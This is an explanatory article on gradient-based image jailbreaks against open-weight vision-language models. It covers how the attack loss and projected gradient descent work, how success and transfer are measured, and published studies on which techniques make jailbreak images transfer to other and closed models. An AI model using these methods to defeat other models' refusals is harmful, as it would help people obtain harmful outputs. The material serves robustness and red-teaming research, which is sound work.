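# Comparing the robustness of open-weight multimodal models to gradient-based attacks: how to choose models, define success and report transfer

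## Gradient-based attacks on open-weight multimodal models

A gradient-based attack on a multimodal model uses the model's own parameters to compute an image or sound that makes the model misbehave. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download those parameters. The files can be large (807 GB for the first open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series; Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.5*), but anyone with enough hardware can run the same computations on them as the developer.

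Researchers run such attacks to compare open-weight models and to test whether an image that breaks one model also breaks others. Most published work is about images and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text.

### How a vision-language model reads an image

LLaVA is the simplest case to follow. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from existing parts in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The image first goes to a vision encoder, a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. The later LLaVA variant in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an encoder that divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

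A language model can't use the image encoder's output directly, because it works on vectors that each represent a token (a word or piece of a word). A small trained network called a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model accepts. In LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, so H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is the converted image vectors. The converted image vectors and the vectors of the user's text form one sequence, from which the language model generates its answer token by token.

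Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector of this assembly, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. Other VLMs of the period contain the same CLIP encoder, so two models with different names and different language models may share a vision encoder.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "early fusion" for models that have no separate encoder and map every kind of input into one shared space from the start. Meta's Chameleon is the usual example. Its image tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into 1,024 discrete tokens, each chosen from a fixed codebook of 8,192 entries, according to *MoMa* (2024), which presents a later design on the same foundation. The transformer then processes image and text tokens in the same way. These models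 are harder to attack with gradients because choosing a codebook entry is a kind of rounding, which has no useful gradient.

The label "early fusion" is not much help because it is applied inconsistently. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) applies it to models with a vision encoder based on MetaCLIP. Qwen applies it to Qwen3.5-9B, although the model card also lists a vision encoder. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) even classes LLaVA as early fusion, while An and colleagues class it as late fusion. An attacker needs to know whether the path from the pixels to the language model is continuous or includes a rounding step. An and colleagues find that vision encoders with continuous output remain the dominant design for image understanding. They mark only nine of the 43 models in their overview as using discrete tokens throughout,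 and all nine also generate images or sound.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A white-box attack uses the attacked model's parameters and gradients to change the image while keeping the parameters frozen. Training does the reverse, adjusting the parameters on fixed images until the model gives the answers its developers want. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the general attack problem as a search for the input that makes the attacker's chosen output most probable.

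In practice the attacker minimises the negative log-likelihood of a target response. Let x be the image, r the text request and y the response that the attacker wants, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | r, x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | r, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce the target response y, and it grows as y becomes less likely. For a target of five tokens, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 11.5 if the model gives each token a probability of 10%, and about 0.5 if it gives each 90%. To get a single image that works for many requests, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) adds up this loss over a set of harmful requests, each with its own target response. When the attack targets several models at once, the loss is also added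 up over the models.

The target response y is only a proxy for compliance, because a model can comply in very different words, or begin as y does and then refuse. The choice of y also greatly affects the success rate. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024), attacks succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests when the target was just a word of assent, and on about 70% when the target also referred to the subject of the request.

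One step of projected gradient descent, the standard method, looks like this:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Backpropagation works back from the loss through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. It yields the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount α in the direction that would lower the loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the permitted range to that range, and the cycle repeats. Rando and colleagues ran 500 steps without the projection, and Schaeffer and colleagues ran 50,000 with a different update rule.

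Attacks differ in how far they may change each pixel. In a bounded attack, each pixel value must stay within some ε of its original value. Madry and colleagues (2017) tested image classifiers this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 120 can finish anywhere from 112 to 128, and the photograph will probably look the same to a person. In an unbounded attack, pixels can take any valid value, and the result may look like coloured static. Rando and colleagues leave out the projection back into the ε range because their attacker has no reason to preserve the picture. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe no bound, and their results were the same whether they started from a photograph or from random noise.

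Whether to bound the perturbation depends on whether the image has to look ordinary to people. A user who wants forbidden help from a model supplies the image and does not care how it looks. An attacker who plants an image on a web page for someone else's assistant to read may need it to pass as an ordinary picture. An unbounded attacker can use every image that satisfies the bound and others besides, so a model can resist attacks well under a small ε and still fail immediately without the bound.

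### Jailbreaks and misdescriptions

The same loss can be used for two goals that papers often mix. In a jailbreak, the target y is compliance with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse. In a misdescription attack, y is a false description of the image, such as reporting a dog when the photograph shows a cat. This second attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal, and the request can be harmless.

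The pixel bound also matters more for misdescription attacks than for jailbreaks. Without a bound, an attacker could replace the picture of a cat with a photograph of a dog, so a misdescription is interesting only if the picture still looks like a cat to people. A jailbreak is a real finding even without a bound, because a model that has learned to refuse a request should refuse it whatever picture comes with it.

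Misdescriptions and jailbreaks probably also differ in mechanism. Disturbing the output of the vision encoder, which several models share, may be enough to make a model misdescribe a picture. But a jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request it has received clearly as text. Rando and colleagues use only requests that the text states in full, so the image contributes nothing except the attack. Evidence that misdescriptions transfer between models is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks do.

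Schaeffer and colleagues tabulated 18 earlier papers by the behaviour each tried to elicit and whether its attack transferred to other models. They recorded a plain "yes" for transfer in four cases. One of those four attacks aimed to produce text of the attacker's choosing, one aimed at misclassification, one at both misclassification and jailbreaks, and only one at jailbreaks alone.

### Surrogates, targets and success rates

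An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. A researcher has three open-weight models, A, B and C, and ten harmful requests. The researcher optimises one image using model A and a separate set of practice requests, then sends each of the ten requests to each model twice, once with an ordinary photograph and once with the optimised image. A judge decides which responses count as successes.

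| Model | Role | Successes with ordinary photograph | Successes with optimised image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | surrogate | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| B | target | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| C | target | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Model A is the surrogate, the model on which the researcher optimised the attack image. Models B and C are targets, on which the researcher tried the image only after it was finished. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which the judge finds that the attack succeeded. The image is close to universal on A, because it works for nine requests that were not used to optimise it. Transfer is success on a target. There is some transfer to C but no sign of any to B, because B's ASR of 30% is the same as its baseline rate, the rate at which it complied when given the ordinary photograph instead of the optimised image.

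Mao and colleagues sort the methods used to judge an attack's success into human evaluation, evaluation by a language model, keyword matching, Perspective API (an automated toxicity scorer) and custom schemes. The choice of method can change the ASR. Suppose two of B's seven failures with the optimised image were rambling answers that neither refused nor helped. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases would count them as successes and raise B's ASR from 30% to 50%.

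Rando and colleagues use "transfer attack" to mean optimising a single image on some requests and then testing it on new requests to the same model, which in the terms above is a test of universality. In one version of their attack on Chameleon, an image optimised on a single request succeeded on 31.3% of 80 new ones, and an image optimised on ten requests succeeded on 72.5%. With no attack, the rate was 2.5%. These rates measure success on the same model, and Rando and colleagues found that their images did not work on other models.

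### What white-box tests are for

One purpose of these attacks is to test a model's worst-case behaviour. Carlini, Nasr, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, asked whether models that behave well with ordinary users still do so when a user constructs the worst possible input. For text, they found that the optimisation attacks of the time missed harmful inputs that brute-force search could find. So a successful attack proves that a dangerous input exists, but failure to find one may only mean that the attack was weak. Attacks using images succeeded easily against the multimodal models they tested.

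Madry and colleagues had better grounds for trusting a failed attack on an image classifier. They started the search from 100,000 random points around a single example and ran each one until the loss levelled off. They took the clustering of the results to suggest that a classifier that withstands projected gradient descent will also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Their finding does not establish the same for a VLM, where the loss passes through a whole language model.

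The other purpose is to use open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones. Nobody outside the developer can compute gradients through a closed commercial model, but anyone can optimise an attack on an open-weight surrogate and try it on the closed model. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) cite the best-known precedent, a 2023 attack that used open-weight language models to find text strings that also jailbroke ChatGPT and Claude. A high ASR on the surrogate is only a precondition, and the result that matters is the ASR on the target. A model that does very badly in the worst-case test can still be useless as a stand-in if attacks on it don't transfer.

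Neither purpose covers the whole risk from open weights. Somebody who holds the parameters can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose, to weaken its refusals without computing an adversarial image. Fine-tuning can even weaken refusals by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless text damaged a language model's safety training, and that turning a language model into a VLM could do the same. None of the eleven VLM families they reviewed in 2024 had received safety training as a VLM. A low white-box ASR would be good news for someone who runs an unmodified copy of the model and accepts pictures from strangers, but it wouldn't rule out the risk that another person downloads the weights and retrains them.

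Researchers disagree most sharply about transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues, who attacked and tested more than 40 VLMs, argue that image jailbreaks rarely transfer unless the surrogate and target models are very closely related. Other researchers report high transfer and argue that better attacks can transfer where earlier ones could not. A third group argues that the published success rates cannot settle the question, because the studies use different judges, baselines and attack budgets and therefore do not measure the same thing.

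## The view that image jailbreaks rarely transfer

The main evidence that image jailbreaks rarely transfer between VLMs is still a study that Schaeffer and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They tested for transfer because earlier results gave good reasons to expect it. Adversarial images often carry over from one image classifier to another, optimised strings of text had carried over from open-weight language models to commercial chatbots, and several groups had already used images to jailbreak VLMs whose weights they had.

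### The models, the requests and the scoring

If an image works on one VLM but fails on another developer's, the cause is hard to identify because the two models probably differ in their encoder, language model, training data and much else. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore worked mainly with Prismatic, a suite of several dozen VLMs that were trained with the same code and differ in known ways. One of them is a reproduction of LLaVA 1.5.

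They also criticized earlier studies for relying on a few VLMs with old language models, many of which had no safety training. So they built 18 of their more than 40 VLMs themselves, pairing each of six language models with each of three vision encoders. The language models were Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3 Instruct, two sizes of Google's Gemma, and one model each from Mistral and Microsoft. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP (a close relative of CLIP), and a combination of SigLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

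Schaeffer and colleagues used three sets of harmful requests with target responses, in case the result depended on the text:

| Set | Where the pairs come from | Pairs for optimisation | Pairs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | An existing benchmark whose target responses all agree and then restate the request | 416 | 104 |
| Anthropic HHH | Conversations in which people tried to provoke a model, edited by hand | 416 | 104 |
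| Generated | Requests by Claude 3 Opus on 51 harmful topics, with responses by Llama 3 | 48,000 | 12,000 |

The images were 512 × 512 pixels. Each of the 50,000 optimisation steps used eight pairs, so each pair in the two small sets was used about 960 times.

Claude 3 Opus then rated the responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to the person asking), and Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The percentages they report are therefore ratings, not attack success rates. A score of 50% could mean that half the responses gave full help and half gave none, or that every response was half useful.

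### Attacks on one model and on eight

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its surrogate in fewer than 500 steps, about 1% of the full run. Models whose language model had gone through safety training were jailbroken as quickly as the others. The images also worked on the test requests, so each was universal for its surrogate.

The same images had little or no effect on any other VLM, even when the target shared the surrogate's vision encoder or language model, and regardless of which set of requests the attack used. The failure with a shared encoder is perhaps the most surprising, since both models extract exactly the same features from the image, although those features pass through a different projector before they reach the language model.

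The usual remedy for poor transfer is to optimise one image on several models at once, so that it can't depend on features specific to one model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three different ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Longer optimisation didn't help. Oddly, jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one alone and reached the same loss.

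The results on the surrogates rule out the simplest version of the objection that the images failed to transfer because the attack was weak. The target models are also not generally immune to attacks optimised on other models. Gupta and colleagues, a later team that includes Schaeffer, optimised strings of text on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tried each string on 14 others. Success on the targets ranged from 0% to 100%. The obstacle therefore seems to lie in the image input, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that each VLM's projector gives images a different geometry.

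The white-box results are not much use for ranking models. If every model fails at about the same speed, the attack doesn't show which one is more robust.

### Nearly identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for cases where transfer should be easier. They took four VLMs with the same CLIP encoder, the same language model and projectors initialised with the same random values. The first VLM was trained on the LLaVA 1.5 instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image optimised on the first VLM raised the score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first VLM itself. The extra training data alone weakened the attack considerably.

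Another test used a single VLM at different points in its training. Schaeffer and colleagues made a jailbreak image using a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from after one epoch (one full pass over the training data). They then tried the image on checkpoints at 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs, and it became less effective the longer the model had trained. At three epochs the score was about 40%, against roughly 30% without an attack. Even that difference may not mean much, because they also report fluctuations of about 10 points from random sampling alone.

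The third comparison tested whether the number of training stages affects transfer. LLaVA's developers trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model (two-stage training), but some developers skip the first stage (one-stage training). Schaeffer and colleagues compared two VLMs that began with identical parts and differed only in whether they had this first stage. An image that jailbroke the one-stage model did not transfer to the two-stage model at all.

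They think the first stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point for the second, and they infer that the way the encoder's output enters the language model is critical for transfer. One comparison is weak evidence for this, but the inference fits the other two tests, where the projectors started out identical and some transfer remained.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the nine VLMs from these three tests and optimised images on one, two or eight of them. Each ensemble of eight left out one VLM as the target. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew, and with eight surrogates the scores came close to the maximum, except on the two-stage model, where even the ensemble of eight had no effect.

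This last experiment makes the earlier failures more believable, because it shows that the same kind of attack, scored in the same way, can reveal strong transfer where it exists. It also means that the view is only that transfer is rare, not that it is impossible. Someone attacking a closed model that another company built from scratch won't have eight near-copies of it. But many companies fine-tune public models for their products, and an attacker who knows which public model a product came from already has one closely related model to work with.

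### The degrees-of-freedom conjecture

Why would images transfer so much worse than text? Schaeffer and colleagues offer a conjecture, which is that an image leaves the optimisation too many degrees of freedom. They compare the number of possible inputs. A text attack that chooses N tokens from a vocabulary of V has Vᴺ possible strings. The best-known text attack used 20 tokens, and with a vocabulary of at most 160,000 that gives

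160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

possible strings, which they round to 10¹⁰⁰. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so 786,432 values in all, and each can take 256 levels. The number of possible images is 256 multiplied by itself 786,432 times. That is a number with about 1.9 million digits, and they round it to 10 to the power of two million.

There are so many possible images that a vast number may jailbreak any given model, and the optimisation stops at the first one it reaches. There is no particular reason for that image to work on a second model. Adding seven more models to the ensemble rules out many images but may still leave plenty for the optimisation to find, which would explain why eight models took no longer to jailbreak than one. Text attacks have far fewer candidates to choose from, so a string that works may be more likely to exploit something that many models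 share.

The size of the input space can't be the whole explanation, however, because attacks transfer between image classifiers, which also have a very large input space. Gupta and colleagues attacked ten classifiers that take colour images of only 32 × 32 pixels. There are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ such images, far more than the number of text strings, yet the attacks transferred well. The classifiers had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting values, but the one-stage and two-stage VLMs were also closely related, and no attacks transferred between them.

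Based on this conjecture, Schaeffer and colleagues expect that reliable transfer may require constraints on the image, regularisation (a penalty that steers the optimisation towards simpler images) or a better optimisation method, and that bigger ensembles probably won't be enough. In their last experiment, however, eight surrogates were enough when they closely resembled the target.

### Other failures to find transfer

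Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Image Hijacks* that image attacks can fail to transfer. Their white-box jailbreaks of a LLaVA model succeeded on up to 92% of requests, compared with 4% for an ordinary photograph. To test transfer, they used a different attack, which forces the model to answer every request with one fixed sentence. Images optimized on LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another open-weight VLM, and the rate was also 0% in the other direction.

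Bailey and colleagues then optimised one image on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, together. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but again 0% on BLIP-2. They had tried several settings and reported the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2, a choice that favoured transfer. During the optimisation, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which they took as a sign that larger ensembles might work. Schaeffer and colleagues later tested this idea with eight models.

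This is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it may seem, because the attack counted as a success only if the output matched the fixed sentence exactly, while a model can comply with a harmful request in many ways. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons worked on both.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, tested actual jailbreaks and measured how often each model complied without any attack. They optimised images on MiniGPT-4 with two published methods, one from Bailey and colleagues, and tried the images on five other models with 1,445 harmful questions. They used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to identify harmful responses.

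| Model | No attack | First image attack (VisualAdv) | Second image attack (ImageHijacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 9.68% | 34.08% | 36.74% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.93% | 15.75% | 17.11% |
| Fuyu | 8.66% | 6.75% | 6.27% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39% | 2.45% | 2.86% |
| CogVLM | 6.95% | 9.68% | 8.38% |
| GPT-4V | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On LLaVA 1.5 and Fuyu, the attack images did slightly worse than no attack. The largest gain on any target was 2.7 percentage points, on CogVLM. With this many questions, that gain is probably not due to chance, but it is far smaller than the rise of about 25 points on the surrogate.

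The test was also weakened by the attacks' limited success on the surrogate. Even on MiniGPT-4 they worked on only about a third of the questions, which left less success to transfer. However, the four open-weight targets were clearly vulnerable to attack through images. FigStep, which needs no gradients and writes the harmful request into the picture as text, succeeded on 15% to 35% of questions on these models but had almost no success on GPT-4V. Chen and colleagues think that GPT-4V resisted the optimised images because it could still recognise the harmful question, which was given in plain text.

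The images that Rando and colleagues optimised on Chameleon also failed on other models. At least one paper from the same period, by Niu and colleagues in 2024, reported successful transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that result, partly because of how the paper counted successes.

### Limits of the evidence and newer tests

Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable attacks on VLMs may exist, but that they were largely unable to find them despite serious efforts. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they concede that optimising the images differently might have changed the findings significantly. This is probably the most important limitation, because the study varied the models a great deal but the attack very little. Its 30 single-model attacks are therefore closer to 30 trials of one method than to 30 different attempts at transfer.

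The term "highly similar" also has no mathematical definition. Before the experiment, most people would have called the one-stage and two-stage models highly similar, yet transfer between them failed completely. Without a way to measure similarity beforehand, the claim that jailbreaks transfer only between highly similar models is hard to refute, because any failure can be explained by saying the models were not similar enough.

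All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer tests of standard attacks mostly support its findings, although the details differ.

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to fine-tuned products. They optimised images on two sizes of the public Qwen2-VL model and tried them on versions they had fine-tuned on a safety dataset. Standard images succeeded on 80% to 99% of requests on the original models. The success rate fell to between 24% and 71% when fine-tuning left the vision encoder frozen, and to 0.00% in every test when fine-tuning changed the encoder, for both model sizes and every limit on pixel changes, including no limit.

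An attack counted as successful only if the response opened with a particular phrase, so the models may have sometimes complied in other words despite scoring zero. A second test makes that less likely, at least for the larger model. In that test, the images made the fully fine-tuned model's continuations of provocative texts less toxic than they were without an attack.

These results complicate the projector-based explanation. Transfer was about the same whether Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the projector along with the language model or the language model alone. Modestly adjusting a trained projector may affect transfer much less than using a different starting point. The encoder evidently matters too, but the training recipes that Schaeffer and colleagues compared adjusted only the projector and the language model.

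Wang and colleagues built on the finding about ensembles of similar models. They added random noise to the encoder's weights during the optimisation, so that the image had to work on many slightly different copies of the public model. Combined with an extra instruction in the text prompt, this raised success on the fully fine-tuned models to 87% for the larger one and 96% for the smaller. Without the instruction, the rate on the larger model was only 18%. Even the improved images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

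*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a standard attack developed on LLaVA 1.5 transferred to a wider range of models. With a single attempt per request, the attack succeeded on 26% of requests on LLaVA 1.6, 36% on Idefics3 and 53% on InstructBLIP. On Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the rate was 1% or lower.

The main results of Lin and colleagues include no baseline rate, so it is unclear how much of the seemingly substantial transfer to the first three models is due to the image. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the same version of LLaVA 1.6 complied with between 21% and 80% of harmful requests without any attack, depending on the benchmark. The image may therefore account for little or none of the 26% that Lin and colleagues report for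 this model.

Cui and colleagues also tested two older gradient attacks, with Qwen2-VL as the surrogate and five other open-weight models as targets. One of the attacks failed on the surrogate itself, so its failure to transfer is uninformative. The other, which optimises an image and a string of text together, succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests on the surrogate. It averaged 5.2% on the five targets, slightly below the 6.0% success rate with no attack. Cui and colleagues' new attack, which constrains the image in roughly the way that should improve transfer under the degrees-of-freedom conjecture, averaged 52% on the same five models.

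## The view that transfer is achievable with better attacks

Other researchers agree that standard image jailbreaks rarely transfer, but they attribute this to the attacks. In their view, an image that jailbreaks only one VLM has overfitted to peculiarities of its surrogate, so its failure on other models shows little about whether a better image would jailbreak them. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the constrained attack by Cui and colleagues.

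### Overfitting to the surrogate

A network overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to attacks in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. They treat the surrogate as the training data, the image as the parameters and the target models as the test data.

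A common remedy is to look for images in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the image or the model make little difference. A rough calculation shows why this should help. Suppose the target's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's, but shifted by a distance s. If the image sits at the bottom of a valley with curvature h on the surrogate, its loss on the target is higher by about

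½ · h · s²

With s = 0.2, a valley with a curvature of 1 adds 0.02 to the loss, while one with a curvature of 100 adds 2, which cuts the probability of the target response to about 14% of what it was on the surrogate. Real models differ in many more ways than a shift, so the formula indicates only the direction of the effect.

Lin and colleagues found that a standard attack on LLaVA 1.5 ended in a very narrow minimum of the loss. The loss at the finished image was close to zero, but changing the pixels by 0.03 in an unfavourable direction raised it above 0.28, and the jailbreak stopped working. Changing the model's weights by only 0.0002 also broke the jailbreak.

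They also removed one band of image detail at a time, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and measured the loss after each removal. After 150 to 250 steps, the attack depended mostly on coarse shapes. By step 750, removing a single band of fine texture made it fail. This may partly explain why longer optimisation did not help Schaeffer and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues' remedy widens the valley and damps the fine texture. They made 100 different images for each request and counted the request as a success if any image worked. On one set of 100 requests, the success rate rose from 53% to 64% on Idefics3 and from 5% to 11% on Qwen2.5-VL. It stayed at 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 it rose from 1% to 2%, a gain of one request that they list as a 100% improvement. The diagnosis may well be right, but the remedy gained very little on the models that had resisted most.

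Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, looked for overfitting in the gradients of models that match images to captions. Using a CLIP model as the surrogate, they optimised perturbations (patterns of small pixel changes) on ordinary photographs, on random noise and on the average of all the pictures in a dataset, which has almost no recognisable content. All three kinds worked on the surrogate. On models with a different architecture, the perturbations from noise and the average picture lost more of their effect than those from photographs, but they kept more of it on another CLIP model. Part of the gradient therefore seems to reflect the surrogate's model family rather than the picture. Yu and colleagues estimate that part and subtract it at each step.

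### Constraining the image and loosening the target text

Cui and colleagues try to prevent overfitting in both the image and the text. They randomly shift, rotate and resize the image during optimisation, and penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. An image that depends on exact values at exact positions fails under these conditions, so the optimisation has to find a more robust one. Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested constraints and regularisation of this kind.

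The constrained images contain patterns that resemble letters and simple shapes, while an unconstrained image looks like noise. Cui and colleagues argue that these patterns transfer because VLMs from different developers all learn to read text in pictures. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The usual text loss rewards only one exact wording, so the optimisation keeps adjusting the image to force that wording out of the surrogate, even if the model would already comply in other words. Cui and colleagues instead reward responses close in meaning to the target text. Many different openings can then satisfy the loss, which reduces the pressure to fit the image to the surrogate's particular phrasing.

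They then removed each change in turn. The target columns below are averages over four models that played no part in the optimisation.

| Version of the attack | SafeBench, surrogate | SafeBench, targets | AdvBench, surrogate | AdvBench, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without image constraints | 89.84% | 51.99% | 63.27% | 29.86% |
| With exact target text | 72.38% | 55.80% | 57.69% | 40.15% |
| Full attack | 81.59% | 71.83% | 72.69% | 57.64% |

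On SafeBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the unconstrained attack scores 8 points higher than the full attack on the surrogate but 20 points lower on the targets, as expected if it overfits to the surrogate. On AdvBench, the unconstrained attack scores lower on both the surrogate and the targets, but the gap is much larger on the targets.

The two changes also depend on each other. The constraints leave the exact-text loss full of sharp local minima that trap the optimisation, and the looser target smooths them out. The effect of penalising abrupt pixel differences is less clear than that of the other components. In a separate test on two models, a mild penalty raised success on Qwen-VL-Chat from 61% to 78% but lowered it on GLM-4.1V from 70% to 67%.

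### Results on eight target models

Cui and colleagues optimised a single image on one surrogate, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, using five requests from each of SafeBench's ten topics. They tested it on the 315 unused requests from seven of those topics, 45 per topic. They excluded legal, financial and health advice because it is debatable whether answers to such requests are harmful. They also tested on AdvBench and on the 1,680 requests of MM-SafetyBench. The judge was a language model trained to recognise harmful responses.

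| Target model | SafeBench, no attack | SafeBench, attack | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 72.70% | 1.92% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.29% | 60.32% | 0.00% | 35.77% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 80.32% | 88.25% | 21.35% | 92.88% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.37% | 67.94% | 4.42% | 30.38% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 66.03% | 2.12% | 30.00% |
| Average | 40.57% | 71.05% | 5.96% | 52.19% |

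On MM-SafetyBench, the average rose from 35.10% to 58.50%. Cui and colleagues also scored the AdvBench responses from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.79 on LLaVA 1.6 and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V, so at least some of the successes were usable answers rather than responses that merely lacked a refusal.

The results for Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V are the strongest evidence against the view that jailbreaks transfer only between closely related models. Neither model belongs to the surrogate's family, yet success on AdvBench rose by 26 and 28 points, although part of the overall gains comes from an instruction that Cui and colleagues add to the text of each request. The two Qwen targets share a name with the surrogate, but Cui and colleagues point out that they came from separate training pipelines. The SafeBench average is harder to interpret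 because LLaVA 1.6 complied with four in five requests without any attack, which raises both averages and leaves little room for the attack to increase compliance.

FigStep, which writes the request into the picture, averaged a 66.54% success rate on the same SafeBench requests. It beat the new attack on Kimi-VL (73.02%) and GLM-4.1V (88.25%). The main advantage of the optimised image is therefore its reusability rather than its success rate. Cui and colleagues used one image for all the requests, while FigStep needs a new picture for each.

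Transfer to closed models was weaker. Cui and colleagues tested small commercial models on a subset of requests that left out the most harmful ones:

| Closed model | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.00% | 38.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.00% | 16.00% |
| Average | 20.00% | 32.26% |

The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, which would mean the attack gained five to seven requests on each. This gain disappeared on larger models, where success went from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues describe this as limited transfer, but these figures show no sign of transfer.

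### Choice and size of surrogate

Cui and colleagues repeated their attack from several surrogates, and success on the other models rose above the baseline each time. This is stronger evidence for the overfitting view than success from one surrogate, which could be luck. It also counts against the assumption that a transferable attack needs an ensemble. Transfer was weaker from LLaVA 1.6, which they attribute to the poor safety training of its language model. That explanation makes sense, because an image optimised on a model that rarely refuses may never have had to overcome a refusal.

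They also varied model size, using the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL as surrogates and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, as targets. Attacks generally transferred better from larger surrogates and to smaller targets. They infer that optimising the attack on a larger surrogate would let it transfer to larger models, and they attribute the failures on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the gap in size between those models and the surrogates.

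This prediction is testable, but there is little evidence for it. Two surrogate sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and all the models in the test come from one developer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also newer than the surrogate, and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to refuse. Cui and colleagues lacked the computing power to try a surrogate of comparable size.

Computing power is not an obstacle to the attack itself. Each step took 7.55 seconds, compared with 6.44 for the plain version, and the run used far fewer steps than the 50,000 that Schaeffer and colleagues used. If the new attack succeeds where theirs failed, the reason is its different objective, not more computation.

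### Attacks that make models misdescribe pictures

The highest transfer rates come from misdescription attacks in which the attacker chooses a second picture and alters a photograph slightly so that a model describes that picture instead. The surrogates are usually not VLMs at all but a few CLIP encoders, which generate no text. If f₁ to fₘ are the encoders, x is the original photograph, x′ the chosen picture and δ the change to the pixels, the basic objective is to maximise

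(1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(x′) ), with every pixel change in δ between −ε and ε

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attack therefore makes the encoders' outputs for the altered photograph similar to those for the chosen picture, while the photograph still looks like the original to a person.

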